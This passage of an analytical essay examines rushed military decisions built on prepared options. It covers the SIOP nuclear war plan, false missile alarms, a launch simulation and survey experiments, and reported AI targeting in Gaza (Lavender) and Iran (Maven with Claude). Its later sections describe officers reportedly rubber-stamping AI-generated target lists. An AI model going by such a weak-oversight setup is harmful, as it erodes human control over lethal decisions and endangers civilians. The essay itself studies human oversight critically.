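Waiting was also risky. The ship's missiles became less effective inside about ten miles, while the Iranians had missiles that could hit a ship from 13 miles away. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and the Navy had since told its commanders that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

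The threshold for firing set out earlier was about 9 percent when a mistake would only waste an interceptor. It rises to 50 percent if shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as losing the battery. But both figures come from comparing firing with never firing. If a crew can wait 20 seconds and still defend itself, waiting adds very little risk and makes sense even when an attack is fairly likely. Training crews to engage early gives up the benefit of waiting.

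### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes, Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screens and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted crews to train with drones flying like airliners, and civilian flights to climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf. General Crist promised to correct the instruction that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. These measures mainly made it easier to classify an aircraft correctly. The new display could also have saved a captain a few seconds of searching, leaving him slightly more time to decide. The chairman noted that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a crew more time, but that this advantage shrinks near an airfield.

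Identification remained a problem for the Patriot. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board called the deficiency behind the accidents "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Board wanted operators to have a larger role, but that would be hard to exercise in one minute without better information or more time. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, written before investigators had reported a cause, says both aviators ejected safely.

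The British changes also dealt mainly with identification. A senior commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and a check after take-off in which each aircraft has to answer a signal from a control authority. Neither would give a Patriot crew more than its one minute to decide. But there is no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder responded to any signal during the mission, so a check after take-off might well have revealed the fault long before the aircraft came near the battery. The Tornado's crew could then have followed the existing procedures for flying home without a working transponder.

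## The United States nuclear war plan and its ready-made options

If sensors indicated a missile attack on the United States, the president would have only minutes to respond, much like a Patriot crew. Nobody could plan a nuclear attack in that time, since it can involve thousands of weapons. Since 1960, American officers have planned attacks in advance and given the president a short list to choose from. These options are the longest-running example of advice prepared for a leader who will have no time to devise an alternative.

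### How the planners built the first plan

Before 1960, American commanders with nuclear weapons largely planned their own strikes, and several sometimes aimed at the same target. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, combined their strikes into one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on the fiscal year 1962 version in September 1961. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, later got most of the text declassified and published it.

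According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the planners cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations that they considered essential. Because one weapon could destroy several neighbouring installations, they needed only 1,060 aiming points.

The number of weapons for each aiming point depended heavily on how certain the planners wanted to be of destroying it. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, a commentary on declassified planning papers, infers that they wanted a 90 percent chance of severe damage to enemy nuclear forces. If every weapon has the same independent chance of success, then

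weapons needed = log(1 − required certainty) / log(1 − one weapon's chance of success)

If each weapon succeeds half the time, the formula gives 1.7 weapons per target for 70 percent certainty, 3.3 for 90 percent and 6.6 for 99 percent. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, likewise told Robert McNamara in February 1961 that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force needed, and that raising it to 99 percent would double it. A president choosing an attack in a few minutes would be unlikely to think to ask about a percentage in the planning guidance.

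The plan's 14 options differed mainly in how much time the forces had to prepare. Option 1 used the 1,004 bombers and missiles that were always ready, with 1,685 weapons. Option 14 assumed at least 14 hours of preparation and used 2,244 bombers and missiles with 3,267 weapons. The president could also order the attack in retaliation or before an expected Soviet attack, and could spare most targets in Eastern Europe.

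Lemnitzer told Kennedy that he could also order the forces not to attack cities directly, but that leaving out any part of the plan carried "certain grave risks". Later bombers relied on earlier weapons to destroy the air defences along their routes, and weapons the president held back might not survive to be used later. There was also "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan" once the president had given the order. Lemnitzer doubted that sparing cities would achieve much, because fallout from strikes on military targets would still kill many millions and the Soviets might not notice the difference.

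Burr retells an exchange from Fred Kaplan's history of nuclear strategy. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not fighting. General Thomas Power led both the planning staff and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. He reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan". Changing the plan was dangerous in large part because the planners had made each wave of the attack depend on the one before.

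Dwight Eisenhower had approved the policy behind the plan. After his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported on the plan in November 1960, Eisenhower said it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He was about to leave office, and the plan took effect the following April. The historian David Rosenberg later called it "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the German war plan of 1914.

### What presidents asked for and what they received

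Six days after his briefing, Kennedy sent Lemnitzer a list of questions, including whether planners could design attacks that left out cities, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The next version, SIOP-63, gave him separate options against military targets, but they were so large that one insider later called them "five choices for massive retaliation".

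Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, gives the size of the five options in 1971, when Richard Nixon was president:

| Option | Weapons | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first at nuclear forces and top command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Strike first at these and other military targets | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first at all of these and at urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
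| Retaliate against all of these | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliate, but spare urban industry | 3,200 | 2,100 |

Even the smallest options used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. The president could also exclude whole countries, such as China or Poland, from the attack, so Shoup's objection had some effect.

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, heard their first briefing on the plan in January 1969 and thought its options were unusable in any crisis they were likely to face. Kissinger asked for smaller options. The Joint Chiefs replied that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger visited the Strategic Air Command in 1970, its officers deliberately avoided discussing certain aspects of the plan. In 1972 he was still warning that a president could be "paralyzed in a crisis" because there was no option short of an all-out attack.

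Nixon ordered a wide range of limited options in January 1974, and the revised plan took effect in early 1976, after he had left office. The process had taken seven years. Military resistance caused some of the delay, but the work was also hard. In 1973 the director of the Joint Staff thought preparing the new options would take up to two years, partly because planners had to find out which targets mattered most.

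Smaller options also had critics. The commander of the Strategic Air Command doubted that the Soviets would recognise an attack as limited if it involved more than a few missiles. State Department planners feared that leaders with such options would become too confident that they could control a nuclear war. Kissinger himself found many of the new options too timid, according to a 1974 memorandum described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*. He thought a very mild strike might encourage the enemy to continue. So a longer list of options would not necessarily have helped the president make a better decision.

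Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan issued further directives on nuclear planning. The military later renamed the SIOP, and Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* gives OPLAN 8044 as one of the later names.

### From detection to the order to launch

Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. Its purpose is to use land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them, so it has the tightest deadline in the war plan. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the missile warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes the stages before the president joins.

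1. Satellites see the heat of the burning rocket motors shortly after launch.
2. Coastal radars detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes. Other radars detect land-based missiles several minutes later.
3. Duty officers at four command posts compare the data in a missile display conference. The command posts belong to the Pentagon, its alternate centre in Maryland, the Strategic Air Command and NORAD, the American and Canadian command that analyses warnings.
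4. If the NORAD commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.
5. If the threat persists, a missile attack conference brings in the president.

An officer then briefs the president on the options. The papers are in the "football", a briefcase that accompanies the president. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) traces the briefcase to the handover from Eisenhower to Kennedy. The president chooses an option and uses a code to prove his identity. Officers send the order, and the launch crews check it and fire. Post, Slovic and McDermott note in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* that the president has sole authority, so nobody else has to agree.

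The available times are a mixture of official figures and estimates:

| Stage | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile | about 30 minutes | Official, 1980 |
| Flight of a submarine-launched missile | less than that, and possibly short | Official, with no number |
| Warning from the radars that track land-based missiles | 15 minutes | Cold War planning figure |
| Assessment, in three false alarms | 3½ minutes, under 6 minutes and 29 minutes | Official records |
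| The president's decision | 2 to 3 minutes at best | Lewis's estimate |

With 3 minutes and five options, a president could give each option 36 seconds.

A missile from a submarine near the coast could leave no time to decide. William Odom, Brzezinski's military aide at the White House, received an early-morning call about such a missile off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The call was probably about the false alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile.

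The deadline applies only to the land-based missiles, because submarines at sea would survive and could fire later. Bombers can also leave their bases before the president decides. The 1961 plan let commanders send them up under "positive control", which meant they would attack only on a further order. A missile can't be called back, so launch under attack makes the decision depend much more on the first few minutes of warning.

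### The false alarms

Warning systems have reported several attacks that were not happening:

| Date | What the system reported | Who doubted it, and why | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Over 200 submarine-launched missiles | American duty officers, because satellites and radars showed nothing | First doubts within 1 minute, verdict in under 6 |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200 submarine-launched missiles, later 2,020 land-based ones | American duty officers, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense | Doubts within minutes, alert over after 33 |
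| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 land-based missiles | NORAD, for the same reasons | Verdict after 3½ minutes, alert over after 17 |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | A Soviet duty officer, because the attack was too small and radars had not confirmed it | Minutes |
| 25 January 1995 | A rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile | Russian officers, because it was not heading for Russia | Minutes |

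The 1979 alarm was the most convincing of the American ones. Someone had accidentally fed a realistic test scenario into NORAD's live displays. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the screens showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. But data sent directly from the sensors to the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command showed no incoming missiles.

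The best account of the timing is a report to Carter by Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown concluded that the system had worked, and he suggested reassuring points for Congress and the press. He wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, though fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes, however, that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, also describes a full alert. Brown had access to the records, but he also had a motive to play the incident down.

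It is also unclear how close the alarm came to reaching the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken that day and was about to call Carter when he learned that the warning was false. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the alarm shortly before nine in the morning, so the call that woke Brzezinski was probably about another incident. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarises a newspaper report from the time, which says that officials had been too sceptical of the alert to notify senior leaders.

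In June 1980 a faulty 47-cent computer chip caused a false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that officers had disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks.

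The Strategic Air Command still acted on the display. Two minutes after the first warning on 3 June, its duty controller sent the bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, but the alert lasted another half hour. During that time the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews ran to their planes again.

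*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, finds no good reason for the conference on 3 June or for the second alert. It concludes that people too easily follow checklists instead of their own judgement, and that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little. Hart and Goldwater were less critical, accepting that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. They also thought checklists would be very useful under the pressure of a real attack.

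The alert on 3 June was easier to justify than the repeat on 6 June. A bomber crew may lose its plane if it waits too long to start the engines, and starting them needlessly only uses some fuel and interrupts the crew's sleep. Nobody took an irreversible step based only on a display.

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, reported a satellite warning as false. By his own account, he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and later admitted that he had not been certain. In 1995 a Norwegian scientific rocket set off an alarm in Russia. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin, who had his nuclear briefcase with him, before officers concluded that the rocket posed no danger.

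These cases are good evidence against the idea that people under a short deadline automatically adopt what a machine reports. Officers also had plenty of practice in doubting warnings, since the American command posts held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. But nobody convened a missile attack conference in the American cases, so they show how officers behaved and not how a president would. The systems also reported an attack without recommending a response. And the cases include only six serious alarms (the four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, and the alarms of 1983 and 1995). If officers acted on one in four such alarms, they would still have rejected all six about 18 percent of the time. The record may also understate how often officers would act on a false alarm, because if they had done so, there might be nobody left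 to study it.

The false picture of 1979 was coherent, but officers could reject it because they had data that had not passed through NORAD's computer. In 1980, nonsensical numbers gave them further reasons for doubt. An AI system that combined all the sensor data would probably produce a more plausible picture, even when it was wrong. If the command posts saw only that picture, calling NORAD would help little unless someone there knew how the system had produced it.

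In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that such a system might not even save time. Its speed could give leaders more minutes, but a system with a good average record can still be wrong in a particular case, so officers would have to check its conclusion and might use up the minutes gained. How long that takes depends on what they can check it against. In 1979, looking at the direct sensor data raised doubts within a minute, whereas reconstructing an AI's reasoning could take far longer.

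### How far the plan is a precedent for AI advice

Presidents have struggled to inspect the war plan. Kistiakowsky got cooperation from Power's staff in 1960 only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving him almost as much authority as the secretary of defense. Burr thinks it is possible that no civilian official has ever seen the complete plan. A president who hears a few options in three minutes therefore depends on thousands of earlier choices about targets, routes and acceptable risks. A leader advised by an AI system would similarly depend on choices inside the system that she could not examine.

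The reputation of computers also helped determine who wrote the plan. The Air Force argued that the work required powerful computers, which the Strategic Air Command had, and this argument helped persuade the secretary of defense to put the planning staff at the command's headquarters. A Navy investigation then found that the command used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting and did the rest by hand.

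The planners had a good answer to the charge that they were taking the decision away from the president. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that after a surprise attack, damage to communications and command would require a simple response, and that too many options would cause confusion. Without a plan, a president would have to improvise while warheads were landing, and would probably choose worse. Kissinger disliked the existing options but agreed that options had to be prepared in advance. He wanted ones that a president "could absorb before a crisis develops", while there was still time to think.

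This defence is persuasive if the president has studied the options in peacetime and the options differ enough to offer a real choice. But the early SIOP prepared Kennedy for little except one enormous attack. Presidents have also varied in how much they wanted to know. Nixon asked many questions when he practised with the plan aboard the airborne command post in May 1969, and his chief of staff wrote that it was "pretty scary". A year later, Nixon showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger asked him to order a study of the plan.

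People had months to review the war plan, which they would not have for a recommendation that an AI system composed during a crisis. Generals, admirals and Kistiakowsky criticised SIOP-62 for its excessive destruction, its fallout and its neglect of fire damage. The plan took effect largely as written, so review did not guarantee correction, but the objections were on record and some shaped later versions.

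An AI system could, however, meet requests that the planners could not. If a president asked to leave China out, it might redraw the attack in minutes, whereas Power could only hope that nobody would ask. But SIOP-62 timed every strike so that the bombers would not fly into one another's explosions, and the officers who received the new version would have had no time to check that its timing still prevented this.

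## Simulated decisions to launch nuclear weapons

Officers never gave a president the list of attack options during the American false alarms, so there is no historical case of a president choosing from it in a hurry. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University in Washington, and Moritz Kütt, of a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation of that choice, called the Nuclear Biscuit after the card that carries the president's codes. Weiner and others have also used surveys to test how the list affects people's choices.

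### Fifteen minutes as president

Weiner and Kütt based the simulation partly on interviews with former officials. Borger (2021) tried it and described the experience in the Guardian article *15 minutes to save the world*. He was in a virtual Oval Office when a siren went off and an officer took him by lift to an underground situation room. A voice in his headset told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that they would kill an estimated 2 million Americans. Meanwhile, a secret service officer was talking to him about helicopters. The siren kept sounding, and it took him a few minutes to remember that he was the president and could have it switched off.

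A clock on the table counted down from 15 minutes. A general from Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, appeared on a screen and warned Borger that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if he had not decided when the clock reached zero. The military aide then opened the briefcase and laid out three options:

| Option | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|
| Limited strike on missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
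| Full-scale strike on nuclear forces | 10 to 25 million |
| Strike that also hits the leadership and war industries | 30 to 45 million |

Even the smallest option would kill at least two and a half times as many people as the Russian attack.

The advisers gave Borger little help in comparing the options. The aide with the briefcase said nothing, as his real counterpart is trained to do, and the national security adviser was stuck in traffic for the first few minutes. Borger does not mention anyone recommending one of the three strikes. But the general pressed him to decide, and an aide asked how he could face his country if he didn't respond. Borger found the pressure to pick one of the three almost overwhelming.

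Borger resisted it. When he asked whether hackers could have caused the warning, his aides said nobody could be sure, and the national security adviser remembered a recent attempt to break into the warning network. Borger rejected all three options and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed. He then froze for the last few minutes of the countdown, unable to think of anything else to do, so he did not use all of the short time he had.

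### What the participants chose

Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project. Kütt told Borger that most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Riles writes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a later interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launched.

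These two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a third of participants is more than "very few". Kütt was speaking before data collection ended, and the later figure may cover more people. The share also depends on how the researchers counted someone like Borger, who responded but refused to launch before the missiles landed. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a deposit of transcripts from the simulation and follow-up interviews, lists two separate studies, one of them in Washington. Neither Kütt's remark nor Riles's figure separates the professionals from the students, although the professionals' choices would be a better guide to what a real government would do.

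After the simulation, participants told the researchers that they had wanted more information but had felt pressed to decide without it. Weiner thought that some had chosen an option just to get the experience over with. This resembles the panic that Janis and Mann expected in people who believe time is running out. According to Riles, Weiner also found that participants fell back on familiar institutional language and tried to protect military assets rather than human lives. The general's warning would have encouraged this concern for military assets, because it focused on the loss of the missiles. In the words Borger quotes, the general did not mention that American submarines could still retaliate if the missiles were lost.

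The simulation is weaker evidence about the effect of time. In a seminar summary published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt describe one experiment and two controlled observations, and conclude that a president is unlikely to decide as rationally as American policy assumes. They mention no group that had longer to decide. Without such a group, nobody can separate the effect of the time limit from the effects of the siren, the general or the attack itself. Some participants may have thought retaliation was right and would have chosen it even with a week to decide. Participants also had 15 minutes, while Lewis estimates that a real president would have two or three.

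The participants' lack of experience is a less serious objection here than in most experiments. Borger reports that the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter took part in realistic drills for this decision. Richard Nixon's 1969 session aboard the airborne command post apparently did not count as a realistic drill. A new president might therefore know hardly more about choosing a nuclear strike than a policy professional in Washington. Members of Congress and more than 30 senior staff also tried the simulation in January 2022, after data collection had ended, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*.

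The participants knew that nobody would die, which may have made them more willing to launch, perhaps out of curiosity about what would happen. The designers also decided how hard the advisers would push. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, was one of the project's partners and funders. The interviews with former officials make the scene more credible, but in a real crisis a general might mention the submarines, and the national security adviser might arrive in time to suggest waiting.

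### When the list includes "do not launch"

None of the three sheets of paper on Borger's desk offered the option of not launching. A president always has that option, but Weiner suspected that a president in a crisis might not think of it unless someone mentioned it. She tested this in a survey experiment she describes in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people could choose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls. Others saw the same kind of list with an explicit option not to launch, and more of them decided against launching.

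The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that these people had not wanted to launch at all, but lacked the presence of mind to reject the whole list and ask for something else. If so, a leader who picks the least deadly strike may be doing so only because nobody has offered her the option of not launching.

Which strikes lost support also helps to rule out careless answering as the explanation for the additional refusals. Respondents who ticked boxes at random would give any new option some support, but they would take it about equally from all the strikes.

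It is less certain that people had forgotten they could refuse. Survey respondents may assume they have to choose one of the listed answers, even if they dislike them all. A president does not have to choose a listed option, and neither did the participants in the simulation. Borger rejected every option despite the pressure, so the low number of refusals in the simulation is better evidence that people overlook an unlisted choice or feel unable to make it. Listing refusal as an option may also have changed some minds by suggesting that the military considered restraint a respectable answer.

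Until the numbers are published, the size of the effect is unclear, and the experiment supports little more than its direction. Scientific American gives neither the number of participants nor any percentages. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, says only that "many" people choose not to launch when they see that option and that most retaliate when they don't see it. It lists a paper on the subject by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and others as a manuscript.

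### A smaller strike beside a larger one

In a related experiment, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults online (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Texas National Security Review, 2026). Participants read that Iran had attacked the United States and that American troops were fighting a ground war they would eventually win. Respondents could choose to continue the war or shorten it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city.

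The researchers randomly divided the respondents into two groups. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other that it would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, both groups learned of a revised plan with two possible targets. Everyone then chose among the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 and the strike that would kill 2 million:

| Strike offered first | Support when it was the only strike | Support for the 100,000 strike when both were listed | Support for the 2 million strike when both were listed | Support for either strike when both were listed |
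|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

When the researchers added the larger strike, which would kill 2 million people, support for the smaller strike fell by about 3 points. Of the people who had first refused the smaller strike, 39 now accepted it, but 45 of its supporters moved to the larger strike and 36 went back to the ground war. Scientific American, writing before the study came out, explained the result as a decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes another look attractive, but the published figures do not show this effect.

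The increase came when the researchers added a smaller strike as an alternative to the larger one. In the group that had first seen the larger strike, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000. The published counts imply that this was nearly one in five of those who had refused to use a nuclear weapon. One respondent wrote that the smaller strike was "kind of like a bargain".

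Switching in this way need not be a mistake. Someone who believes that saving 20,000 soldiers justifies killing 100,000 civilians but not 2 million could act on that belief only once the smaller strike was an option. In the group that saw the smaller strike first, 31.6 percent accepted it on its own, which shows how common this view was. If only the number of deaths mattered, support in the other group should have risen from 27.6 percent to about the same level, but it rose to 40 percent. Each figure comes from more than 1,200 people, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

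So perhaps a third of the rise came from people who would have accepted the smaller strike anyway, and the rest came from considering the larger one first. An adviser who proposes a larger strike and then a smaller one could win support for a strike that the leader would have refused if she had heard about it first. The people who saw the smaller strike first had already made up their minds about it, which may be why the comparison affected them so little. In the alien-medicine experiment, too, people followed poor advice less often if they had to give their own answer first.

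The comparison pushed some people towards a nuclear strike, but 59 people across the two groups who had supported one changed their minds when they saw both death tolls side by side. One of them wrote that the civilians, unlike the soldiers, had not chosen to take the risk.

Which figures a briefing includes also affects support for a strike. When the researchers left out how many American soldiers would die in the ground war, 13.8 percent of respondents supported the strike that would kill 100,000. When the article put the number of soldiers at 40,000, half supported it. Some of this increase is reasonable, since saving more soldiers' lives is a stronger reason to end a war. But even a figure of 100 soldiers raised support above 20 percent, though a leader who read no figure would be unlikely to assume fewer deaths than that.

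The differences between the newer survey's randomly assigned groups are better evidence than the overall levels of support, because similar people in each group answered nearly the same questions. The overall levels should not be read as predictions. Scientific American reports that in the 2017 experiment that introduced the Iranian scenario, about 56 percent of respondents supported the smaller strike and 48 percent the larger one, with 20,000 soldiers at risk. The newer survey found less support for both strikes, even with 40,000 at risk.

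### Who writes the list

The reliance formula introduced at the start compares what a person would have chosen alone with what an adviser recommends. It misses the influence found in these surveys, because nobody recommended anything. When a president asks for the options, examines all three and picks the mildest, someone else has already settled that the answer will be a nuclear strike. She may still sincerely believe that she made her own decision, and she has done some checking, so her choice isn't automatic adoption. Talbert's commander, who could only approve or refuse a single target, had the same problem with fewer options.

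Nobody could explain every feasible alternative in 15 minutes, so whoever shortens the real list of options has great power. Borger notes that someone in the military does this, without diplomats or ethicists. An AI system that drew up the options in a crisis would have the same power, even if its designers had forbidden it to recommend one. The designers might think the ban protects the leader's independence, but the system would still decide which strikes to compare, in what order, and whether to include doing nothing.

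Neither survey put respondents under a time limit, so lists influence people even when they can think for as long as they like. Whether haste makes the influence stronger is untested. It plausibly does, because Payne's hurried students looked at only about half as much of the information on the screen, and thinking of an option that is not on the screen takes extra effort. But haste could also weaken the comparison effect if a rushed leader doesn't compare the death tolls. An experiment could test this by giving people the same lists with and without a time limit.

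A missing option is also easier to add in some crises than in others. "Do not launch" needs no preparation, so an adviser can simply add it to the list, or a rule can require it. But the blockade of Cuba took days of planning before Kennedy could order it.

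## AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

In war, officers already choose from lists compiled by software, though the lists contain targets to bomb rather than ways to retaliate. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, the software reportedly produced these lists much faster than staffs used to. The Israeli and American militaries say that people made the final decisions. How much those people checked the targets is partly disputed and partly secret.

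### The reports about Lavender

In 2023 and 2024 two news sites, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published investigations into the software that the Israeli military reportedly used to find bombing targets in Gaza. The best-known system, Lavender, was said to mark people as suspected militants. Amoroso and colleagues summarise what anonymous military sources told the two sites. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, and that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases, and sometimes marked people with a loose connection to a militant group or none.

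The Israeli military denied this when the Lavender report appeared in April 2024, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that international law and the military's own rules allowed the attack.

Both sides therefore accept that Lavender exists and that analysts used it. They disagree about whether officers treated its output as a list of people to attack, and about how carefully anyone checked it. Amoroso and colleagues write that the 10 percent error rate "is known", but they take the figure from the same press reports. Their conclusion that Israel broke the laws of war also depends heavily on those reports being right.

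If the source described the procedure correctly, it comes very close to automatic adoption of Lavender's recommendations. A 20-second check of a target's sex could stop an attack on a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it could not show whether a man was a militant. If Lavender marked 100 men and was wrong about 10, all 10 would pass the check.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish the unavoidable shortage of time in a nuclear alert from the shortage superiors create when they expect people to keep pace with a machine. These officers faced the second kind, since no incoming missile forced them to hurry. The targeting division's output reportedly rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and a source complained that superiors judged its members by how many targets they produced. An officer who overruled the software and turned out to be wrong could also expect personal blame, whereas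 one who accepted a bad target could blame the AI. Longer reviews would not remove this incentive to accept the software's targets.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, relied on the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated attack plans, including the direction and the munitions.

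Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts differ on what Claude did. Citing the Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true if Claude drew attention to a site, and an officer or another part of the system then made it a target.

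Kane and Chaudhry put the whole campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Under American doctrine, a proposed target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. The Pentagon has not said how many people did this work in February or how many targets they rejected.

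Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them (CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*). Officers would probably have chosen targets such as known missile bases without Maven, so even a very high approval rate would not prove that they deferred to it.

### How many minutes per target

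The average time for reviewing a target follows from the number of targets and the number of reviewers:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours each works per day × 60 / targets per day

An article in War on the Rocks on human oversight of targeting divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision. That figure is right only if the reviewers take one target at a time around the clock. The next table instead assumes that each reviewer spends 12 hours a day only on reviewing targets. The numbers of reviewers are also assumptions.

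| Assumed reviewers | 100 targets a day (Gaza, as reported) | 342 a day (Iran, average strikes) | 1,000 a day (Iran, first day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 72 minutes | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 6 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes | 36 minutes |

Every target passes through several stages, and the stage with the fewest people has the least time for each one. Fifty analysts could spend half an hour on each target, but if one commander had to approve them all, he or she would have 43 seconds for each. A staff can also review targets before a war starts. If ten people had reviewed the first day's thousand targets over five days, they would have had 36 minutes for each instead of 7.

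The reported number of targets in Gaza does not explain why officers reportedly reviewed them so quickly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 100 targets in 33 minutes. Either Lavender supplied far more than 100 names, or the officers reviewed each one much faster than they needed to.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reports.

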